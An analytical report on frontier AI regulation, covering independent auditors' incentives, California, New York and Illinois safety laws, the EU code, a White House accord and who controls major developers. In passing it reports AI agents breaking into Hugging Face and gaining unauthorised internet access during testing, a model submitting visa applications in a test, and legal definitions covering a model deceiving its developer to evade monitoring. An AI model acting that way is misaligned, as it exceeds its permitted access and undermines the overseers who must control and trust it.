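Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced at a meeting with lawmakers in September 2026 that the company supported parts of the bill. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The July text had clear advantages for OpenAI. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including outside audits, so OpenAI could have dealt with one national system. The company would have picked its own IVO and kept the initial decision to release a model. Its largest American rivals would have faced the same costs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also had more to gain than most from an outsider's approval. OpenAI may sincerely want audits and still prefer a version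 that leaves it a lot of control.

The day after CBS reported OpenAI's support, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking for more: binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). FAR.AI, which tests developers' safeguards, signed the letter.

Trahan's revised bill gave the coalition part of what it wanted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the new version no longer overrode stronger state laws. It still relied on IVOs and set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined it, though Trahan said they were still talking. Dropping the override removed one of OpenAI's likely reasons for supporting the July text, and large developers may now have to satisfy both a federal IVO and a state auditor.

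Neither version is law, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Developers will need auditors before the licences are available. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### Whether IVOs would compete by being lenient

If developers choose their IVOs, an IVO can win business by being easy to satisfy. Supporters of the model answer that a lenient IVO would lose its licence and therefore all its clients.

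A simple calculation shows when that threat works. Suppose an IVO has n clients, all worth the same, and a harsh report always loses the client concerned. Honesty then costs it one client. If it approves a dangerous model instead, there is a probability q that the government finds out and revokes its licence, which costs it all n. Leniency is a bad bet when

q > 1/n

An IVO with six clients has a reason to be honest if the chance of exposure is above about 17%, but with two clients the chance has to exceed 50%. With one client, the threat of exposure gives the IVO no reason to be honest, because it loses that client either way. Since there are few large developers, most IVOs would have few clients unless one or two firms did nearly all the work.

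But if one or two firms dominated, the government might not dare to revoke their licences. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold illegal tax shelters, prosecutors agreed to put off the criminal case and eventually drop it. The collapse of Arthur Andersen had left only four large accounting firms, and many people feared the consequences of losing another. If the only competent IVO lost its licence, developers could hardly obey a law requiring them to hire one.

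Credit rating agencies are probably the most worrying precedent. Companies selling bonds usually pay the agencies to rate them, and financial rules gave official weight to ratings from agencies the American government recognised. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission the power to revoke an agency's registration in 2006, but the three biggest agencies kept theirs and still dominate the business.

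The ratings failed in public, but a careless check for biological risk may have no visible effect for years. Clark and Hadfield's model works best when governments can measure results, as they can with car crashes. A regulator that waited for results on catastrophic risk would learn too late which IVOs had been lenient.

The July text gives officials a better way to check an IVO's findings. The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to reproduce them, much like a back-check in Gujarat. This could push the chance of exposure well above 17%, but only if officials used the power often and chose someone other than the original IVO for the repeat assessment, neither of which the bill requires.

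The July text also protects a licensed IVO from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt any existing evaluator, and few would take the work without protection. But the bill's fines apply to developers, not IVOs, so the main deterrent to misconduct by IVOs would have to be the risk of losing their licences.

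Revoking licences also doesn't address leniency that the government has already approved. Each IVO proposes its own methods, so a developer could compare IVOs and hire the one with the easiest approved plan. That IVO could follow its plan and keep its licence as long as nothing visibly went wrong. Strict minimum requirements would limit this. For biological risk, they could specify how long experts must spend trying to get dangerous help from a model without its safeguards.

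All of this assumes that officials are willing and able to act. The Commerce Department already has a small division that assesses new AI systems. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the division's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. An Under Secretary in the same department could face pressure to let an IVO keep its licence because a favoured developer liked it, or to revoke the licence of an IVO that had embarrassed that developer.

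Europe tightened control of its medical device certifiers after the breast implant scandal. It introduced unannounced factory visits and reassessed the certifiers, and some lost or gave up the right to approve devices. When stricter rules for devices followed, the remaining certifiers could not keep up. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates for many older products, so that hospitals would not run short.

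## What governments require and what companies have promised

Frontier AI developers in the United States can release a model without anyone's approval. California requires them to publish safety information, New York will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois will add a compulsory audit in 2028. The federal government has mostly relied on companies' promises, including the White House accord of September 2026. The European Union can act against a dangerous model, but usually only after it has gone on sale, whereas a pacemaker needs a certifier's approval before it can be sold there.

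| | Who writes the safety standard | Who checks | Who sees the result | Largest penalty | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nobody routinely, though the attorney general can investigate | The public sees redacted documents; the state also gets incident reports and risk summaries | $1 million per violation | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody routinely, though state officials can investigate | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Nobody |
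| Illinois' safety act | The developer | An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | The public and the state see a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Nobody, on safety grounds |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Legislators set general duties, the code adds detail, and the developer sets its own risk limits | The developer, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | The AI Office gets full reports; the public may get a summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission, usually after the model is on the market |
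| White House accord | The developer | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | None | The company |

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California passed SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and it would have imposed liability for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. Newsom objected that the bill would restrict every use of frontier AI in the same way and did not fit the pace of the technology. He then asked a group of researchers and policy experts for advice, and their report shaped SB 53.

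California's SB 53 covers any company that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. The company must publish a report with each new model that describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover cybersecurity, the company's decision-making and the dangers of models that only its own staff use. Companies can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

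New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in exchange for amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement. Levi and colleagues point out that New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days.

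None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety for models. A developer could set a very high threshold for biological risk and still comply, as long as it described the threshold honestly and kept to it.

The laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. The definition is almost the same in Illinois and California, and covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt and the break-in happened during a hacking test, so OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it had nothing to report.

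### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

The experts whom Newsom consulted recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, because AI changes quickly, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Because developers know the most about their models, the law lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose what they did, and gives officials ways to check it.

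California would learn from the disclosures and write better rules later. For instance, if five developers published their methods for testing biological risk and one method kept missing dangers that the others found, the state could eventually require a better method. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case for starting small, but adds that the law's value depends on how the state carries it out and whether it keeps its definition of a frontier model up to date.

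So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. California's attorney general can sue a developer that lies or ignores its framework, but only if someone notices the violation. If a developer said that biologists had spent 100 hours trying to get dangerous help from a model when the real figure was 40, state officials would probably find out only if an employee told them, because they do not routinely see the logs. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that without outside verification, the state will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. ARI also quotes the California experts' warning that "transparency alone is insufficient", which they based on the tobacco industry's success in misleading the public.

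Singer and colleagues largely accept this. They call the law a first step and say that California needs more capacity for testing and assessment, and enough information about serious incidents. They also leave important choices to the officials who implement it, such as how detailed a framework must be. Depending on how strictly officials read the law, a developer could have to give numbers for its biological threshold or could need only a paragraph stating its good intentions.

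Some people who worked on the Carnegie study have since moved to organisations with a stake in its subject. One co-author now works at Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another co-author went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

Developers have reason to like this kind of law, since a company can meet three nearly identical state laws with one set of documents. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard, an idea it calls "reverse federalism". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core measures, including a published framework and risk assessments, in rules outside the United States too.

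### The Illinois audit, step by step

Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law's audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. The details below come from the Illinois General Assembly's published copy of the enrolled act, the final text that Pritzker signed.

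The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a large company cannot avoid the law by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, if that is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports might not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

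The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring such experts. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which do not yet exist in any detail for frontier AI, so the first few auditors will probably have to write their own procedures and defend them.

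The act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but it does not define a financial interest. Owning shares in the developer would clearly count, but it is less obvious whether a large consulting contract would. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. The act does not require a developer to change auditors after a few years or prevent it from dropping one that criticised it, so the auditor still has a reason to please the developer.

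The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can make the auditor read files on its premises and can limit note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or access to a version of the model without its safeguards. An auditor could argue that the model is necessary material, but the developer might disagree, and the act provides no quick way to settle the dispute.

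At the end, the auditor writes a report that covers:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- who worked on the audit and what conflicts of interest they had;
- the methods the auditor used and the kind of information it saw.

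The lead auditor has to sign the report, which puts one person's reputation behind the result.

This audit covers the part of the act about frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different part, so an auditor could find a developer compliant without checking whether it reported incidents on time. The auditor would have more reason to check if the developer's framework promised prompt reporting.

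Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer apply the same redactions to their copy, so they could learn that the auditor criticised the biological weapons test without being able to read why.

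The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, making a false statement about risk and failing to follow the company's own framework. Victims of a violation cannot sue under the act. Even the smallest developer the law covers, at the $500 million threshold, earns about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum first fine, and the publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

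From January 2027, Illinois also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a yearly disclosure statement that names their main owners. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act gives officials no power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

### What an audit finds when the company wrote the rules

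Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor will be independent, but will mostly verify that the developer followed a framework the developer wrote. The act lists ten subjects the framework must address, such as thresholds and cybersecurity, and lets the developer decide what to promise on each.

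The table shows how much depends on the wording. In each invented case the developer releases a model after testing it for biological risk.

| What the framework requires | What the developer did | What the auditor would probably report |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 hours of testing by biologists | Tested for 40 hours | A material deviation |
| "Appropriate" testing by biologists | Tested for 40 hours | Substantial compliance |
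| 100 hours, until the developer changed it to 40 the day before release | Tested for 40 hours and published its reasons for the change | Substantial compliance |
| At least 100 hours of testing by biologists | Tested for 100 hours with questions that were far too easy | Compliance, perhaps with criticism of the company's internal controls |

The public gets the same 40 hours of testing in the first three cases, but only the most specific promise leads to a bad report. Breaking its own framework can cost a developer up to $3 million and lead to an embarrassing audit, so the safest advice its lawyers can give is to promise less. Gallagher pointed out that Anthropic had already put its duties under California law into a separate, thinner document. An audit law that doesn't set a minimum for what developers must promise could make frameworks vaguer.

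An auditor could still find many problems. The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk whatever the framework says, and a skipped test or a backdated approval is a violation if it breaks a promise in the framework. The assessment of internal controls also lets the auditor report problems the framework doesn't cover, such as a manager overruling the head of biosecurity's objection to a release without recording a reason. If an audit found nothing wrong because the company had promised almost nothing, it would at least make it easier for journalists, customers and legislators to see how little the company had promised.

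Legislators could fix much of the problem by setting a few minimum requirements and having the auditor check those too. The federal FRONTIER Act would instead have licensed outsiders judge the largest developers' frameworks.

### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The EU requires the outside check earlier than Illinois does. Its AI Act requires a company whose general-purpose model could pose a systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce the risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties.

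Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The duties in the AI Act are compulsory whether or not a company signs, so a company that does not sign must find another way to show that it meets them.

Developers that signed the safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks before it goes on the market, as well as testing it themselves. One of those risks is help with chemical and biological weapons. The evaluators must get enough access, information and time to do the job.

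A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The second is when it looked for qualified evaluators early on, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are reasonable, since a minor update may not need a full test and few organisations can test for biological risk. But the developer first judges for itself whether an exception applies.

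The developer then sends a report with its risk assessment and the evaluators' findings to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer cannot remove trade secrets from the AI Office's copy, so European officials can read information that may be withheld from Illinois officials. National security law may still require some redactions.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and have the AI Office or independent experts evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the limit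 would be $600 million, 200 times the largest fine in Illinois for a single violation. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Much of this power applies only once a company puts a model on the European market. Officials would struggle to use it against a research model used only inside an American laboratory, even if that model could break into computers in Europe. A developer could also release a model everywhere except Europe, though it would lose many customers.

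### The White House accord

The accord, formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, was the US government's response to a summer of AI security incidents. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Nvidia mainly makes the chips that AI developers use. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

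Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to do four things:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas that include cybersecurity and biosecurity, and make sure they do not break into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
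3. Bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people.

These four layers resemble the arrangement many banks use, and a company that took them seriously would be safer. But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it intends its biological filter to stop only the most obvious questions, an auditor could correctly report that the filter was operating as intended. The accord also lets a company choose between an auditor and an evaluator, so a test of one model might be enough to comply. It sends the findings to the board but does not require the company to show them to the government or the public.

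The second promise depends on managers listening to staff. Duball describes a New York Times investigation, published on the day of the signing, that found OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had pushed for faster testing. An internal team with the power to check the controls might have changed the outcome, but only if executives could not overrule it.

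The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the one-page accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that the companies already had enough to lose. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes his prediction that the companies would "be policing each other". Nuclear operators do this, but with the backing of an insurer and a regulator. The accord gives signatories no right to inspect each other's records.

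### The task force and the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee AI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman (quoted in Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October and told developers to report incidents (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

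The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee by then.

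Dates make the promises much easier to check, since by New Year's Day anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. Oddly, the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against. Auditors hired early could object to weak standards before the company adopts them, but if they help write the standards, they will later be partly checking their own work. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

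A company that missed every deadline would face no penalty under the accord. The task force could criticise the company publicly, and the government could buy AI from other suppliers, but the accord does not require officials to do either.

### Supporters and critics of the accord

Supporters like that the accord leaves room for technical progress. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that innovation includes better safety methods (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory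 standard but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The accord also brings in auditors quickly. Its signatories are due to hire them about three months after signing, a year before Illinois will require auditors. The signatories could still make the accord the first stage of something stricter. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start", and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

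Critics doubt that the companies have promised much. Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Associated Press reports that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what the accord contains. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the agency that hacking incidents like the recent ones would have worse consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

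Critics and supporters disagree less about the four steps than about what happens to a company that ignores them. An accord that kept the same text but added a published audit report and a fine for missing the deadlines would answer many of the objections. The signatories have good reason to prefer the current version, because it lets a company that finds a dangerous result decide for itself what to do about it.

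In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up another voluntary arrangement alongside the accord. It invites developers to give national security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models, for up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order does not let the government approve or block a release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework it uses for these reviews, arguing that the public has to be able to oversee the government as well as the companies. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly officials reviewed a model.

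### Broken promises under consumer law

A company that breaks a voluntary promise can still face legal trouble. The FTC enforces a long-standing federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. If a developer falsely advertised that biologists had tested its model, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive without a new law on AI.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began in the summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. A subpoena gives the FTC access to a company's internal records, which California's officials do not routinely get.

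Consumer law works best on specific claims. The FTC could disprove a statement that a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, but it would struggle to prove that a company's internal controls were not "robust". A developer that made no public claims about biological testing would give the agency little to challenge. The FTC also usually can't seek fines until a company breaks an order the agency has already won against it.

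The inquiry also creates an awkward overlap, because the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. Developers might take the accord more seriously because one of the people asking about their progress can investigate them, but they might also be less open with the task force about an accident.

### Proposals to let the government block a model

Two proposals in Congress, both described by Hashim and colleagues, would go much further than the accord or the state laws. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain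 new capabilities. Both proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force.

Requiring a regulator's approval is very different from letting the regulator object. American drug law used to let a company sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration stopped it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, wanted better evidence about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She had to repeatedly return the application as incomplete so that the 60 days would not run out. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for approval.

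An agency that is short of staff will miss dangerous products if companies can release anything it doesn't object to. Requiring the agency's approval before release would instead delay safe products. An AI regulator would almost certainly be short of staff at first.

The main argument for blocking a release is that some mistakes cannot be undone. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot recall the copies the way a car company recalls cars with faulty brakes, and a fine would not help people in an epidemic that the model had helped to start. A binding rule would also help developers that want to be careful. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals would have carried on, but a regulator could hold all American developers to the same standard.

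Current tests may not be good enough to support such decisions. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one new model in 100 is dangerous, and that the regulator's test catches 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the regulator would block 9 dangerous ones and 99 safe ones, or 11 safe models for every dangerous one. Blocking would still be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model did more than 11 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. That is easy to believe of a model that could help someone start an epidemic. But if only one model in 10,000 were dangerous, the ratio would be about 1,100 to one, and blocking would be much harder to justify.

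Delays can also do harm. In the 1970s some heart drugs reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, and critics blamed the stricter American approval rules. A regulator that delayed an AI model might also delay the medical research or security fixes that people would have used it for. Officials tend to get more blame for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful, so they may be too cautious. Large developers could afford to wait for a decision, but a small competitor might run out of money.

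A government could also use the power for other purposes. In China, companies must register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, and the tests cover political content as well as safety. An American administration could delay a model because it disliked the company's politics, or approve one quickly because it favored the developer. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the grounds for blocking to a few catastrophic risks, making the regulator publish its reasons, and letting developers appeal quickly to a court. A judge would then need enough technical help to decide whether the evidence of biological risk was real.

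Approval at release would also come too late for some dangers. The model that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research model, so the MONITOR Act's approval rule might never have applied to it. The SAFE AI draft fits that case better, because evaluators inside OpenAI could have seen the agents' unauthorised internet access in May. Those evaluators might have become too close to OpenAI's staff, but unlike outside evaluators at developers today, they would have worked for an agency with the power to stop a release.

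For the most dangerous capabilities, a narrow power to block models seems easier to justify than a duty to approve every advanced model. The regulator would rely less on weak tests and need less work from a small staff, though it would have to see models early enough to object. Neither proposal would change much soon. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not begin until the second half of 2028, after Illinois' audit duty takes effect.

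## Who owns and controls the frontier developers

As long as no American official can block a release on safety grounds, the company decides whether to go ahead, and whoever can replace its directors has ultimate control over that decision. At most companies each share carries one vote, so control requires a large stake. The leading AI developers use special shares and other legal arrangements that separate control from ownership. The table gives the most recent figures for five of these developers, though the figures are from different dates.

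| Developer | Who has control | Share of the company | Votes | Who could overrule management on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive | 13.4% (October 2026) | 60.6% | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, founders | About 6% in ten-vote shares, plus non-voting shares (early 2025) | Just over half between them | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree |
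| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, founder and chief executive | About 42% (before the 2026 merger with xAI) | About 79% | The board, which Musk can replace |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | 26% (November 2026) | Appoints and removes every director | The foundation's safety committee, or the board |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust and seven founders | Trust: none. Founders: at least 11% between them, before the November 2026 listing | The Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders have 50.1% of the vote on the rest | The board, most of whose members the Trust elects |

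### How 13% of the shares can carry 60% of the votes

A company with dual-class shares gives some shares more votes than others. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 13 of them with ten votes each, and other investors hold 87 with one vote each. The founder then has 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%. If a founder holds a fraction x of the shares, and only those carry ten votes, the founder's share of the votes is

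10x / (10x + 1 − x)

This is more than half whenever x is above 1/11, so a founder needs only about 9.1% of the company to control it.

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta but controls about 60.6% of the votes, according to Gerut (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. Most of his shares carry ten votes each. He could outvote all other shareholders combined in a board election.

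A founder's control can shrink if the company issues new shares to other people or if the founder sells some of the ten-vote shares, which at Meta become one-vote shares when Zuckerberg sells them. The company in the example could issue 42 new one-vote shares and leave its founder with a bare majority. Gerut reports that, according to a filing, Meta could issue about $700 billion of new stock before Zuckerberg reached the same point.

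In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of shares that removes most of this limit. Every shareholder will receive one non-voting share for each share they already own. Zuckerberg wanted to keep control while funding his philanthropy and preparing for a proposed Californian wealth tax, which he had told directors might make him leave the state. *Meta deal shields Zuckerberg from California wealth tax bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that he promised in return to remain a resident for eight years. The directors negotiating with him could not have outvoted him at a shareholders' meeting, and they discussed resigning if they could not reach a deal.

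Once Meta distributes the new shares, half of its stock will be non-voting. Zuckerberg could in principle keep his 60.6% of the votes while cutting his stake to 6.7% by selling all his non-voting shares.

Alphabet has had non-voting shares since 2014, which is why Page and Brin can hold just over half the votes with a small block of shares that carry ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about whether to release a model, the other shareholders could decide who sat on the board.

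Musk's figures come from a filing SpaceX made with the US communications regulator before it acquired xAI in February 2026. The merger may have changed them, and so may the stock-market listing that SpaceX was already promoting to investors in early June (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). But Musk held a very large majority of the votes before the merger. If he still does, a director who tried to hold back an xAI model would need his support to stay on the board.

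### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls this corporation.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the two main powers of OpenAI's foundation. The foundation appoints and removes every OpenAI director, although it owns only 26% of the stock. Its Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. For example, the committee could stop a model after management had accepted its biological weapons test. If the committee does not intervene, the chief executive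 or a designated alternative makes the final decision.

The directors of OpenAI's foundation choose their own successors, and many of them also sit on the company's board. A director who approves a business plan in one meeting may therefore have to judge its safety in another. OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

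The foundation also has a lot of money at stake. O'Brien gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, which would make a 26% stake worth about $220 billion. The foundation can spend that wealth on charitable work, so its directors could sincerely believe that a profitable release serves the public. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

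OpenAI cannot easily change these terms on its own, because it agreed to them in a memorandum with California's attorney general, who in return did not object to the restructuring. If OpenAI weakened the foundation's powers, the state could take it to court. The strength of this protection depends on who is attorney general at the time.

OpenAI's non-profit board has overruled management once, when it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and it reversed that decision within days. There is no public record of the safety committee halting a release against management's wishes since the restructuring. OpenAI announced its pauses in 2026 as company decisions, and the public cannot tell what part the committee played in them.

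OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but said it had not decided when to list. If the foundation keeps its current rights, public investors could buy much of the company without being able to elect any of its directors. A listing would force OpenAI to disclose more about its governance, which would help outsiders check whether the foundation's board is independent.

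### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders thought this legal form was too weak. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form allows directors to consider the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. The company therefore created a trust and gave it special shares with the right to elect directors. The Trust was meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It began with one of five board seats and was to gain a majority in stages, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

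The Trust now elects and removes four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the company's listing documents, the Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Except where a Risk Report needs its approval, the Trust would normally have to act through the directors. For example, if the chief executive accepted a bad biological test result, the four directors it elects could vote to stop the release or dismiss him.

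That majority depends on all four of the Trust's seats being filled. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that one of them has additional approval requirements. If it stayed empty, the board would be split evenly between three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by the founders' votes. In early October, shortly before the listing, loops (2026) recorded in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's seats was vacant and that the chief executive could break a tie under the rules then in force.

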